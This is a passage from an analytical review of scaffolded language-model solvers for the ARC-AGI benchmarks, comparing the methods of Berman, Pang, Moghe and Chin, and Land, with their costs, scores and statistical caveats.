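4. If there is still no perfect instruction, the scaffold puts the five best into one pooled prompt, and Grok-4 writes five new instructions that combine what worked in each.

The solver thus tries at most 40 instructions. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous record was 25%.

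Berman gave up Python because the rules in ARC-AGI-2 often depend on context, and the programs for them became long and brittle. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), a write-up by an AI company, gives an example. In all three demonstration pairs of one puzzle, a red line divides the grid and a pattern lies to its left. In one test input the line is yellow and stops short of the edge, and in another it is green with the pattern on its right. A program that searches for red cells reproduces every demonstration but fails on the test inputs. An English instruction that mentions only "the dividing line" still makes sense, because the model reading it can work out which line is meant.

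That flexibility makes the check less reliable. A model can misapply a correct instruction, as GPT-4 often did in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, or get the right answer from a vague one by guessing what the writer intended. The score of an English instruction therefore depends partly on the model that follows it. Chollet raised a related worry in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He believed that o3 searched through programs in ordinary language, which another model has to judge, and that this judgement might fail on unfamiliar material. Berman's scaffold is safer in one respect, because it compares the resulting grid with the known answer cell by cell.

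English instructions also take more compute to test than Python programs. For a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, checking 40 instructions takes 120 extra model calls, whereas running 40 programs takes almost no compute. Trelis says in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the method did not work with any model weaker than Grok-4.

English was probably no better than Python, even for Grok-4. A Python solver built on the same model, described below, scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, only about four puzzles out of 120 behind Berman's English-based solver. When Imbue tried evolving rules purely in words, it found no significant gain and a large rise in cost. It settled on Python, but asked the model to describe the rule in words before writing the code. To favour programs that would still work on the test input, it based a small part of each program's score on simplicity and on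 a model's rating of how well the program suited the test grids. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method solved 95.1% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Berman's progress with Python probably stalled more because of the models of the time than because of the language.

### Why more instructions in one prompt can hurt

Berman found that a pooled prompt doesn't always beat a revision of a single instruction, even though it contains more information. Grok-4's chains of thought are long, and for many puzzles, putting more than two instructions in the prompt pushed the exchange over the token limit and the response stalled. Even when everything fitted, the extra material sometimes made the reasoning worse. Lei and colleagues had seen something similar when they gave models all their knowledge about grids at once. Berman doesn't explain how this limit of two fits with his final design, which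 pools five instructions. That design tries the pooled prompt last, so the problem at least affects only puzzles on which everything else has failed.

Berman also asked whether the pooled prompts in his 2024 solver were worth their cost. If a pooled prompt costs twice as much as a single revision and is only 30% more likely to work, the same money is better spent on two single revisions.

### A library that carries over between puzzles

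Greenblatt's and Berman's solvers start from scratch on every puzzle. If the model works out how objects fall in one puzzle, it has to work it out again in the next. Eric Pang tried to avoid this repetition by keeping a library of programs, as he explains in *arc_agi*, the write-up published with his code.

For each puzzle, Pang's solver runs every program in the library on the demonstration inputs and scores the results. It picks two programs at random, weighted towards higher scores, and shows them to Grok-4 along with their errors. Grok-4 writes new programs, and the solver adds the best of these to the library. Pang first ran the solver through the 1,000 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, generating one new program for each, which left 538 programs in the library. On the semi-private puzzles, the solver then needed only ten model calls per puzzle. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1, at $2.56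 per puzzle, and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

The library resembles Tan and Motani's hand-written toolbox, but the model wrote the contents. Pang was inspired by DreamCoder, a 2020 system that also builds up a library but starts from operations that people choose. He objects that when such a system solves a puzzle, nobody can tell whether it generalised or whether the chosen operations already contained the solution. He therefore started with an empty library. In Chollet's terms, he used experience on the training puzzles in place of priors supplied by a person.

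Pang doesn't report a run with an empty library, so the library's contribution is unknown. Ten attempts with feedback would have helped Grok-4 even without it. Berman's solver had no library and scored slightly higher on both sets, but cost more than three times as much on ARC-AGI-1. This suggests that the library saved money but did little to help solve harder puzzles.

### How much of the rise came from better models

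Berman's 2024 solver scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, and his later one scored 79.6%. But the later solver also used a different model, Grok-4, which scores 66.7% without a scaffold, more than the 2024 solver. It is fairer to compare each solver with its own model, as in the table below. Scores are percentages on semi-private puzzles, and the last column gives the share of the model's failures that the scaffold turned into successes.

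| Solver | Test | Model alone | With scaffold | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5 | 43 | 40 |
| Berman 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1 | 14 | 53.6 | 46 |
| Berman 2025, Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 66.7 | 79.6 | 39 |
| Pang, Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 66.7 | 77.1 | 31 |
| Berman 2025, Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0 | 29.4 | 16 |
| Pang, Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 12 |

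The scaffold's contribution on ARC-AGI-1 shrank from about 40 percentage points to about 13. It changed much less as a share of the puzzles the model failed without the scaffold, so the gain in points shrank partly because Grok-4 had few puzzles left to solve. These figures don't show that English instructions were a better scaffold than evolved Python. Testing that would require running both of Berman's scaffolds on the same model.

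Berman's and Pang's solvers each scored about 50 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* treats this fall as a sign of limitations that all such systems share. But Grok-4 without a scaffold fell by almost exactly as much, so both scaffolds added about as many points on the harder puzzles as on the easier ones.

Imbue gave the same scaffold to different models, the reverse of what happened between Berman's two solvers. On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, code evolution raised the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0%, Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.1% to 95.1%. It fixed 25% of the weakest model's failures, 42% of the middle model's and 59% of the strongest model's. This is the pattern one would expect if the search mostly multiplies an ability the model already has, though the puzzles were public and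 the ones a strong model fails may include many near misses.

### Whether the model or the search finds the rule

Neither GPT-4o nor the selection among its programs could do this alone. Picking one program out of 8,000 supplies at most 13 bits of information, since 2¹³ is about 8,000. Even a program of ten symbols, each chosen from 100 possibilities, takes about 66 bits to specify, and choosing symbols at random would take around 10²⁰ attempts to find it. Many programs express the same rule, which reduces the number of attempts needed, but hardly to a few thousand. GPT-4o must therefore supply most of the information, by making sensible programs far more likely than random ones.

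People supplied that information to the brute-force solvers of 2020 by choosing which grid operations to combine, but even that is often not enough. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to evolve programs from a fixed set of operations without a language model. Evolution solved a modest number of the test puzzles, and random search solved none.

Greenblatt concludes that GPT-4o does some real learning from the examples in its prompt. He argues that three claims can't all be true: scoring 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning on each puzzle, choosing among a few thousand programs isn't learning in the usual sense, and language models never learn while running. He accepts the first two, so he rejects the third.

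Chollet instead thinks that models like GPT-4o store millions of small programs from their training, and that they retrieve and apply whichever one the prompt triggers but cannot combine them into something new. On that account, sampling thousands of times gives the model thousands of chances to retrieve a program that happens to fit. The scores are compatible with both views, because a correct program looks the same whether the model assembled it or remembered it. But retrieval alone does not easily explain why the revisions succeeded. GPT-4o repaired the particular errors in its programs, and this worked at a far higher rate than fresh sampling.

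Training can also put some of what a search finds into the model's weights. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* presents SOAR, a method that trains the model on its own search attempts and then searches again, because a fixed model limits how far evolution can get. SOAR reached 52% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

How much of the result to credit to Greenblatt rather than GPT-4o was also open to dispute. One reader of his post objected that a person had studied the test and designed a procedure for it, and that GPT-4o had only taken over part of the work. Greenblatt replied that people would find it odd to say that engineers don't do engineering just because they rely on schools and design software. At 1,024 programs, his improvements to the prompt added five points, which is small compared with the total gain, but this understates his contribution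 because the first prompt already contained hand-written examples. He also noted that sorting the puzzles into many categories, each with its own prompt and tools, would probably raise the score but would somewhat defeat the point of ARC.

### Buying skill with search

Search can raise a system's skill, as can the priors and experience that Chollet warned about in 2019, but his formula doesn't count search. ARC Prize has raised this objection separately. It accepts that a system can look intelligent if it eventually gets the right answer by trial and error, "but not if it needs 100 guesses first". It estimates that simple enumeration with no AI could solve at least half of ARC, and that beating the test this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

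Melanie Mitchell makes a similar complaint about Greenblatt's solver in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. She isn't sure that it does any abstraction, and compares it to a chess computer that looks ahead through huge numbers of moves, whereas a good human player recognises the kind of position. She argues that being better at abstraction reduces the need to search.

ARC Prize agrees that people also propose rules and check them against the examples, but says they consider only a handful of candidates before checking. The disagreement is about the number of guesses, not the checking, which uses only the examples every solver receives. By that measure, later solvers are much better. The number of programs or instructions per puzzle fell from about 8,000 to 500, then to 40 for Berman's English solver and 10 for Pang's solver.

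These counts understate how much the later solvers search, though, because a reasoning model can consider and reject many rules in its chain of thought before it writes one down. A single call to Grok-4 may therefore include a good deal of search. Cost per puzzle includes this hidden work and is a better measure, but the published figures are rough. Pang estimated $400 for Greenblatt's solver and $29 for Berman's first one by multiplying the largest number of programs each could write by the price of one ordinary attempt. Moghe and Chin repeat both estimates, which are probably too high. Greenblatt put the cost of his whole project at around $40,000, and it covered 200 scored puzzles, so he can't have spent more than about $200 on each. Berman's solver stayed within a limit of $10,000 for 500 puzzles, or $20 each, by stopping early on easy ones.

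Cost comparisons between companies' models are just as uncertain. Berman describes his 2025 solver as 25 times more efficient than the o3 preview, which was then thought to have cost $200 per puzzle for a slightly lower score. ARC Prize has since recalculated the cost of that run as $26 per puzzle at newer prices, which reduces the advantage to a factor of three. ARC Prize puts the cost of paying a person at roughly $5 per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, Berman's solver costs somewhat more than a person and Pang's costs about half as much as a person, so by 2025 cost was a much weaker objection on those puzzles.

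However efficient the search becomes, it still needs a way to check whether a rule is right. ARC comes with a nearly reliable test for this, but most problems don't, as Berman pointed out in 2024. Without known answers to test a rule against, another model has to judge it, and that model may make the same mistakes as the one that proposed the rule.

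## One model under four scaffolds: a controlled comparison

Greenblatt's and Pang's solvers differed in model, puzzles and number of tries as well as in scaffold. In July 2026, Moghe and Chin published a comparison that kept the model and puzzles the same. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 under four conditions. They turned off the thinking mode that makes it a reasoning model and did not train it on ARC.

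### From one call to a team of agents

In the simplest condition, called one-shot, the model receives the puzzle in a single call, as text grids with numbered rows and columns, and must return only the output grid. The second condition, structured chain of thought, changes only the form of the answer. The model must fill in a "reasoning" field before the grid field, and the prompt tells it to analyse the patterns there.

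The other two conditions use agents, each the same model running in a loop with tools it can call. The Explorer-Definer Pipeline separates looking for patterns from writing the program.

1. Five explorers study the demonstration pairs independently. Each has a private scratchpad, a tool for noting patterns and a budget of about 100,000 tokens. The prompt tells explorers to be exhaustive and to examine symmetries, colour mappings, spatial transformations, objects and counts.
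2. Each explorer writes a summary containing a general rule, an outline of a procedure, its observations and a rating of its own confidence. The summaries come to about 4,000 tokens each.
3. Five definers each read the demonstration pairs and all five summaries. Each one describes the transformation in words and writes a Python program for it.
4. A computer runs the programs on the demonstration inputs. If a program gets at least half of the pairs right but not all, its definer sees the failures and can revise it once.
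5. The scaffold ranks the programs by how many pairs they get exactly right, merges those that give the same grid on the test, and submits the top two grids.

Definers often produce the same wrong rule, so without the merging, two copies of one wrong grid could use up both answers.

The fourth condition, the Reflective Orchestrator, keeps the explorers and the final selection but lets each definer keep revising for up to 15 rounds and, up to three times, send out two new explorers with a note about what to look for. According to the prompt, the note should be mostly negative, listing rules that have failed and features of the pairs that no rule has explained. Moghe and Chin reasoned that explorers without such a note would probably repeat the first group's mistakes.

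| Condition | Answers per puzzle | Puzzles solved (%) | 95% interval | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 15.50 | 12.00 to 19.25 | $0.002 |
| Structured chain of thought | 1 | 30.00 | 25.50 to 34.50 | $0.004 |
| Explorer-Definer Pipeline | 1 | 54.75 | 49.75 to 59.50 | $0.25 |
| Explorer-Definer Pipeline | 2 | 57.50 | 52.75 to 62.50 | $0.25 |
| Reflective Orchestrator | 2 | 67.25 | 62.75 to 71.75 | $0.62 |

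The 52-point rise from the first row to the last slightly overstates the improvement, because the single-call conditions had one answer per puzzle and the orchestrator had two. The second answer added 2.75 points, or 11 puzzles, to the pipeline's score.

Adding the reasoning field nearly doubled the score, whereas in *Hypothesis Search*, asking GPT-4 to state a rule before producing the grid barely helped. DeepSeek V3.2 has a thinking mode, and some of what it learned for that mode may carry over when the mode is off. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of stating a rule from the benefit of writing more text.

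Moghe and Chin paid $0.30 per million tokens read and $0.38 per million written, so the agents' $0.62 per puzzle covers between 1.6 and 2.1 million tokens, compared with about 6,000 for the one-shot condition. They describe their scaffolds as doing without heavy computation, but the bill is low mainly because the model is cheap, and the scaffolds use a large number of tokens.

Moghe and Chin also conclude that how a scaffold organises its calls matters as much as how many it makes. To test this fairly, they would have needed to spend the same money on unorganised calls. The pipeline's $0.25 would have paid for about 60 chain-of-thought answers, and they could have submitted the two most common grids. They report no such run, but it might have done well, as a similar vote did for Kankariya and Arık.

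### A puzzle with two rules that fit

One evaluation puzzle shows how the orchestrator can succeed where the pipeline fails. Each input has a block of one colour inside a larger block of another. The output adds an outer border in the inner block's colour, and the hard part is working out how thick it should be. Two rules fit all five demonstration pairs.

The first rule depends on the shape of the inner block. If the block is square, the border is as thick as the block is wide. If it is a longer rectangle, the border is one cell thinner than the block's shorter side. The second rule uses either the gap between the edges of the two blocks or the difference between their colour numbers, whichever is larger, with a special case for inner blocks of a single cell.

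| | Inner block | Shape rule | Arithmetic rule | Correct thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4 by 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | larger of 2 and 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Pair 2 | 1 by 1 | 1 | special case = 1 | 1 |
| Pair 3 | 2 by 2 | 2 | larger of 1 and 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Pair 4 | 3 by 3 | 3 | larger of 2 and 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Pair 5 | 1 by 1 | 1 | special case = 1 | 1 |
| Test | 4 by 4 | 4 | larger of 1 and 5 = 5 | 4 |

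All five of the pipeline's definers chose the arithmetic rule. Their programs reproduced every demonstration output, so checking them against the demonstration pairs could not show that the rule was wrong. On the test, all five programs drew a border five cells thick, so the selection step had only one grid to submit.

In the orchestrator, four of the five definers made the same mistake. The fifth questioned the arithmetic and sent out two explorers. Its note contained a list of failed formulas, along with questions about whether the thickness was the smaller of the inner block's width and height and whether it mattered that the block was square. The note gave the gap as 1 in every example, but the gaps were 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The question about shape was a good one, though, and the explorers returned the shape rule. The definer then wrote a new program, which also reproduced every pair. Merging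 reduced the five programs' outputs to two distinct grids. The scaffold submitted both, and the second was correct.

Moghe and Chin give more credit to the tool that sends out explorers than to the definer's care. The tool did let the definer act on its doubt, but the definer's question already contained most of the answer. The fifth definer also had to raise its doubt before submitting the arithmetic program, because a definer stops as soon as one of its programs reproduces every pair.

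A scaffold could have ruled out the arithmetic rule in this puzzle with much less compute by recolouring the demonstration pairs at random and discarding any program that stopped working. The rule subtracts one colour number from another, but colour numbers in ARC are arbitrary. If pair 3 used colours five apart instead of two, the puzzle would be the same, but the rule would give a border of five instead of two.

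The shape rule may not be quite right either. Its clause about rectangles is based only on pair 1, and subtracting one from the shorter side looks like an ad hoc fix. The test's inner block is square, so the correct answer doesn't show whether that clause is right.

### Candidates drawn at random and candidates chosen

A scaffold can fail a puzzle because none of its programs is correct, or because it has a correct program but submits grids from other programs. To find out which was happening, Moghe and Chin compared the grids their scaffold chose with grids picked at random from the same programs' outputs.

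They used an estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Suppose a scaffold produces *n* candidates for a puzzle, of which *c* are correct, and draws *k* of them at random. The chance that at least one is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The lower term counts all the ways to draw *k* candidates and the upper term counts the draws that contain only wrong ones. For the border puzzle, the orchestrator had five candidates with one correct. There are 10 ways to draw two candidates from five, and 6 of them miss the correct one, so

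$$\text{pass@}2 = 1 - \frac{\binom{4}{2}}{\binom{5}{2}} = 1 - \frac{6}{10} = 0.4$$

With two correct candidates the chance rises to 0.7, and with four it is 1, because any draw of two must include a correct one. For a single draw, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, which is 0.2 for the border puzzle.

The binomial formula is right on average because it covers every possible pair of candidates. If each candidate independently has a chance *p* of being correct, any given pair fails with probability (1 − *p*)², so the expected share of failing pairs is also (1 − *p*)². Using the observed success rate of 0.2 in place of *p* gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)² = 0.36, but this shortcut gives results that are too low on average. The difference matters most when there are few candidates. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) with 200 samples, 50 of them correct, and ten drawn, the shortcut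 gives 94.4% and the formula 94.8%.

ARC's own pass@2 differs from this one because the solver chooses which two answers to submit. On the border puzzle, a random pair of programs would have succeeded 40% of the time, while submitting the two distinct grids was certain to succeed. The selection step accounts for the gap between the two measures.

### Too few right programs to choose from

Averaged over all 400 puzzles, a random program from the pipeline was right 46.40% of the time. Choosing two grids raised the score to 57.50%. Moghe and Chin report that this was about 95% of what a perfect selector would score by solving every puzzle for which at least one of the five programs was right. A perfect selector would therefore have scored around 60.5%, only about three points more. For the remaining 39% or so of the puzzles, none of the five programs was right. On most puzzles, either nearly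 all of the programs were right or none were.

So the pipeline was limited by the rules it could generate, much as GPT-4 had been in *Hypothesis Search*. The 95% figure overstates how good the selection step is, because the scaffold can submit two of five programs, many of them duplicates, and so rarely has many different programs to choose from.

The number of explorers affected the score more than the number of definers. With one explorer, the pipeline scored at most 45.5%, even with five definers. It reached 52.75% with two explorers and 57.50% with five. Definers reading the same summaries mostly wrote the same programs, and in the five-explorer version each definer after the third added less than a percentage point.

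Moghe and Chin then predicted that a scaffold would do better if it widened the range of rules, and they present the orchestrator as the test of that prediction. The orchestrator's two chosen grids scored 9.75 points higher than the pipeline's. A random program from the orchestrator was right 56.21% of the time, 9.81 points more often than one from the pipeline. A better selection step cannot change the success rate of a random program, so the programs themselves must have improved.

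That much is sound, but it confirms less than the paper suggests. Both scaffolds used the same selection step, so selection could hardly have caused the gain, but no run tested whether better selection would help. The result also doesn't show that sending out explorers midway caused the gain. The orchestrator also let definers revise for up to 15 rounds instead of once, and it could use 30 more explorers on a puzzle than the pipeline had, because each of its five definers could send out six. The pipeline's score was still rising at five explorers, so the obvious comparison is with a pipeline that starts with 15 or 20, which Moghe and Chin did not run.

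The evidence that the new explorers helped is indirect. The orchestrator solved 45 puzzles that the pipeline missed, and for 31 of these the winning definer had sent out explorers. It solved 40 that all three other conditions missed, 30 of them with new explorers. But definers send out explorers when they struggle with a puzzle, and the pipeline had failed on all of these, so new explorers would often appear in these runs even if they contributed little. Moghe and Chin say they left out the decisive test, running the orchestrator without the ability to send out new explorers, because of its cost.

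Another of their results casts some doubt on the check against the demonstration pairs. About 66% of the orchestrator's definers ended with a program that reproduced every pair, but 56% of its programs were right on the test, so at least one in seven of the programs that passed the check must have been wrong. Wrong programs that passed were much rarer in *Hypothesis Search*, but its puzzles were easier, and a definer with 15 rounds has more chances to patch a wrong rule until it fits the pairs.

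### How certain the 9.75 points are

The orchestrator's lead is 39 puzzles out of 400. To judge whether the lead could be due to the particular puzzles in the set, Moghe and Chin used a *paired bootstrap*. They drew 400 puzzles at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then calculated the orchestrator's lead on this new set, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 6.50 to 13.25 percentage points, and the orchestrator was ahead in all 10,000 sets.

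"Paired" means that each drawn puzzle brings both scaffolds' results with it. Most puzzles are easy for both scaffolds or too hard for both, and these cancel out. The orchestrator solved 45 puzzles that the pipeline missed, so for a net lead of 39 the pipeline must have solved 6 that the orchestrator missed. Only these 51 puzzles affect the lead, and a standard formula gives nearly the same margin as the bootstrap:

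$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{45 + 6 - 39^2/400}}{400} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

If the two scaffolds had worked on separate sets of 400 puzzles, the margin would have been about 6.7 points. Moghe and Chin give 9.25 for the unpaired case because they add the two scaffolds' separate margins, which overstates the benefit of pairing.

The bootstrap accounts for chance in the choice of puzzles but not for variation between runs. Moghe and Chin ran each condition once and informally estimate that a repeat could move a score by about two points in either direction, which is far too little to erase a lead of 9.75 points.

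### Removing the scratchpad and the feedback

The researchers also removed two parts of the pipeline, one at a time. Removing the definers' private scratchpad lowered the score by 5.75 points (interval 2.50 to 9.00), to 51.75%. It also cut the cost by 32%, so the scratchpad may have helped simply by giving the definers room to write more. Even without it, the pipeline scored over 20 points more than the structured chain of thought.

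Without feedback from failed demonstration pairs, the score fell by only 0.75 points, or three puzzles. The interval runs from a loss of 2.00 points to a gain of 0.25, so the true effect could be zero. Feedback produced larger gains in *Hypothesis Search* and Greenblatt's solver, but this pipeline allows only one revision, and only for programs that are already at least half right. It also has four other definers, which may get the puzzle right at the first attempt. Moghe and Chin add that a revision usually adjusts the definer's existing rule, which doesn't help if the rule is of the wrong kind.

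The small effect therefore applies to one round of feedback in this pipeline. The orchestrator relies much more on feedback, and nobody has measured how it would perform without it.

Moghe and Chin also did not run a version in which the definers read the same summaries but wrote the grid themselves. The pipeline's first answer scored 24.75 points higher than chain of thought, but without that version, their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the explorers and how much from having a computer carry out the rule.

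### The same scaffolds on a second model

Moghe and Chin repeated the comparison with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to see whether the gains were specific to DeepSeek V3.2. Rate limits restricted them to 99 of the puzzles and three definers. The table shows how many of the 99 each model solved.

| Condition | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 15 | 17 |
| Structured chain of thought | 32 | 28 |
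| Explorer-Definer Pipeline | 59 | 48 |
| Reflective Orchestrator | 69 | 54 |

Both models improved at every step. On Qwen3, the orchestrator solved only six more puzzles than the pipeline, and the interval for that difference runs from 0 to 12 points.

Moghe and Chin read this as support for their claim that the harness, not the particular model, drives the gains, but the table only partly supports it. The conditions rank in the same order for both models, but the gains differ in size. The same scaffold added 54 puzzles to DeepSeek V3.2's score and 37 to that of Qwen3, which started two puzzles ahead and finished 15 behind. A one-shot score is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will use a scaffold. DeepSeek had trained V3.2 specifically for work as an agent, which may partly explain its larger gain.

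### What the fixed model leaves open

All 400 puzzles are public, because ARC Prize's semi-private testing was not open to experiments like these. Moghe and Chin argue that any advantage from public puzzles applies equally to all four conditions and so cancels out when they are compared. But five explorers writing at length may recall a partly memorised rule that a single call would miss, so some of the scaffold's gain could come from better recall.

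The researchers also chose the number of explorers, the number of definers and the temperature based on scores on the same 400 puzzles. They note that similar settings scored within a few points of the best, so this probably inflated the pipeline's result only slightly. The puzzles also influenced the orchestrator, though less visibly, because the researchers designed it after reading through the pipeline's failures on them.

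Moghe and Chin switched off the model's thinking mode, which made the comparison cleaner but its practical meaning harder to judge. Explorers that try out ideas in a scratchpad do much of what a reasoning model does in its chain of thought, so the scaffold may have replaced the ability they had switched off. They did not run a single call with thinking on to find out. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on the semi-private puzzles of 89.0% for DeepSeek's V4 Flash in July 2026 and 94.5% for V4.1 Flash in September. Those are newer models on different puzzles, but their scores suggest how quickly a better model can make such a gain unnecessary.

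These scaffolds rely less than most on rules supplied by people. The explorers' prompt mentions nothing more specific than symmetry, colour mapping or counting, most of which is core knowledge. The model wrote every pattern and program itself, and the negative notes came from its own failures, so little of the gain can come from rules that Moghe and Chin wrote in advance. But they did not sort the puzzles by kind of rule, so we don't know whether the gain is as large on kinds the prompt doesn't suggest. They also did not run the scaffolds on ARC-AGI-2, and they acknowledge that the gains might be smaller there, or might partly reflect memorised puzzles.

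## ARC-AGI-2: solvers that dropped detailed instructions, and models that caught up

In February 2026, the solver with the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2 used puzzle prompts that contained almost no advice. Johan Land, an independent researcher, had tried reasoning templates, strict answer formats and hints about common ARC patterns, but dropped them because his results got worse with them. His solver scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles, at $38.99 per puzzle, when the best single model scored 54.2%. Within about four months, single models with no scaffold had scored higher than his solver.

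### Up to 29 independent attempts

Land's solver makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 makes 21 of them, Google's Gemini 3 makes seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. Each attempt runs without access to the others.

1. Eight attempts receive the grids as comma-separated text. Four of these also get a request to think for longer.
2. Ten attempts receive the whole puzzle as a picture.
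3. Eleven attempts write a program, which a computer runs on the test input.
4. The solver starts with eight text and code attempts. If these strongly agree, it skips the rest to save money.
5. Three further calls to GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each judge reads the full reasoning and the answer grid from every attempt, often 30,000 to 80,000 tokens in all, and names its first and second choice. It may also compose a new grid from parts of several attempts.
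6. A first choice earns a grid two points and a second choice earns it one. The solver submits the two grids with the most points.

The text prompt names the test, explains that the numbers stand for colours, and asks the model to infer the transformation and apply it, without prescribing any steps. It also asks for an explanation detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct the solution.

Land tested the solver on the public evaluation puzzles himself, and it scored 76.1% at $19.69 per puzzle. In that run, when an attempt used code, the model could run its program and revise it. In ARC Prize's semi-private run, the model had to write each program in one go, because the privacy mode ARC Prize uses with OpenAI disables tools. Land thinks this explains part of the three-point difference. He had also tuned the final settings on the public puzzles, which could explain some of it.

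### What pooling and judging added

The 120 public puzzles have 167 test inputs in total. Land's records show how many the solver would have got right with different methods of choosing two answers from the same attempts.

| Way of choosing | Test inputs solved |
|---|---|
| The two most common grids | 120 |
| Judges, choosing only among the attempts | 127 |
| Judges, also allowed to compose a new grid | 128 |
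| A perfect choice among the attempts | 144 |

Land presents the judges as central to his method, but most of the gain seems to come from making many attempts. A simple vote would have solved 120 of the 167 inputs, or 72%. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% on the semi-private puzzles, at $1.90 per puzzle. The two scores use different puzzle sets and slightly different scoring, so the 19-point difference is only a rough estimate of what pooling attempts added. The judges added about another five points and accounted for 13% of the total cost.

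The judges gained their five points on puzzles where most attempts were wrong in the same way. In one public puzzle, the rule is to stamp a pattern at marked places. Twelve attempts gave one wrong grid and eight gave another, so a vote would have submitted both and failed. The judges found that the attempts applied the stamp in the same way and differed only at the edge of the grid, where the demonstration pairs don't show what to do. They used the two allowed answers to cover both possibilities, and one of these was the only correct grid in the pool.

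The judges failed in a similar situation on another puzzle. Its demonstration pairs show water flowing downwards, and one test input adds walls that block the flow. A few attempts handled the walls correctly, but the judge discarded them as outliers. In all, the judges chose a correct grid for 127 of the 144 inputs that had one in the pool, or 88%, compared with about 95% for the selection step in Moghe and Chin's pipeline. Land's judges had a harder job because they chose from up to 29 attempts instead of five, and because answers drawn directly from text or images have no program to check against the demonstration pairs.

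Some puzzles suited one way of presenting the grid. In one, which resembles magnifying a small region, seven of the ten image attempts were right, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the eleven code attempts. In another, which involves tracing a boundary, only code attempts succeeded. Of the 130 inputs that received all 29 attempts, seven were solved only by code attempts, six only by image attempts and two only by text attempts. These counts somewhat overstate the value of mixing formats, because two batches of attempts from the same prompt would also each solve a few inputs that the other missed.

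### The advice Land took out

Unusually, the paper lists what did not work. The table gives each discarded idea, the effect Land reports and the measurement behind it.

| What Land tried | Effect he reports | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| One call writes hints, a second solves the puzzle | Attempts became more alike | No figures |
| Separate calls identify objects, identify the transformation, then solve | Later calls misread the notes from earlier ones, and attempts became more alike | No figures |
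| A template with named reasoning steps | Worse on the hardest puzzles | No figures |
| Hints to look for symmetry, rotation, colour mapping and similar patterns | Worse on the hardest puzzles | No figures |
| Rewording the prompt after studying failures | Worse on the hardest puzzles | No figures |
| Answers in JSON, a strict data format | Lower scores | No figures |
| Other ways of writing the grid as text | Poor choices cost around 10% of performance | Nine formats compared, on earlier models |
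| Recoloured, rotated or mirrored copies of the demonstration pairs, for testing programs | Little benefit, and some copies broke the rule | Argued from examples |

Land writes in his abstract that prescriptive templates and iterative refinement "systematically" make the attempts less diverse and the results worse, but his evidence is much weaker than that word suggests. He did not run the full solver with and without a template or a list of hints, because one run on the public puzzles costs about $2,400. He also acknowledges that nobody has compared independent attempts with step-by-step refinement at equal cost. His claim rests on his judgement after several months of adjusting a very successful solver, much of it on models older than the ones he finally used.

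The claim about refinement is also too broad, because the code attempts in the public run included running programs and revising them in response to errors. Land objects to passing notes from one call to the next. A hint from an earlier call is an opinion, unlike a program's error message, which is a fact about the puzzle. If the hint is wrong, every attempt that uses it will start from a mistake.

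Land argues that recolouring the demonstration pairs seldom exposes a wrong rule, because a program that overfits the original pairs will usually fit recoloured ones as well. The border puzzle that Moghe and Chin's pipeline got wrong is an exception, since the wrong rule used arithmetic on the colour numbers and recoloured pairs would have exposed it. Rotated copies are riskier because they can contradict a correct rule. If the rule is that objects fall down, a quarter turn produces a pair in which they fall sideways.

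### Why advice might lower a score

Land suggests that detailed instructions could do harm in two ways. A model may put effort into following the instructions instead of solving the puzzle. The instructions may also push all the attempts towards the same few rules, so that if one attempt misses the right rule, the others miss it too.

The second effect can be large even if no single attempt gets any worse. Suppose that each of ten attempts has a 10% chance of being right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

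$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If all ten always give the same answer, it is 10%. A scaffold that makes one attempt would score the same either way, but one that makes 29 and then picks the best would lose most of its advantage.

Telling the two effects apart would require comparing, for each prompt, how often a single attempt succeeds and how often at least one attempt in the pool does. Land reports neither figure for the prompts he discarded. He measures diversity only by the overlap between text, image and code attempts in the final solver, which doesn't show whether a list of hints would have made the attempts less varied.

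Another possible explanation, which Land doesn't discuss, is that the short prompt works partly because the model already learned the advice in training. His prompt opens by telling the model that it is solving a task from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. If the training data included a lot about ARC, that name may be enough to make the model consider symmetry, rotation and colour mapping. Listing those patterns would then add no information, and could only draw the model's attention away from patterns not on the list.

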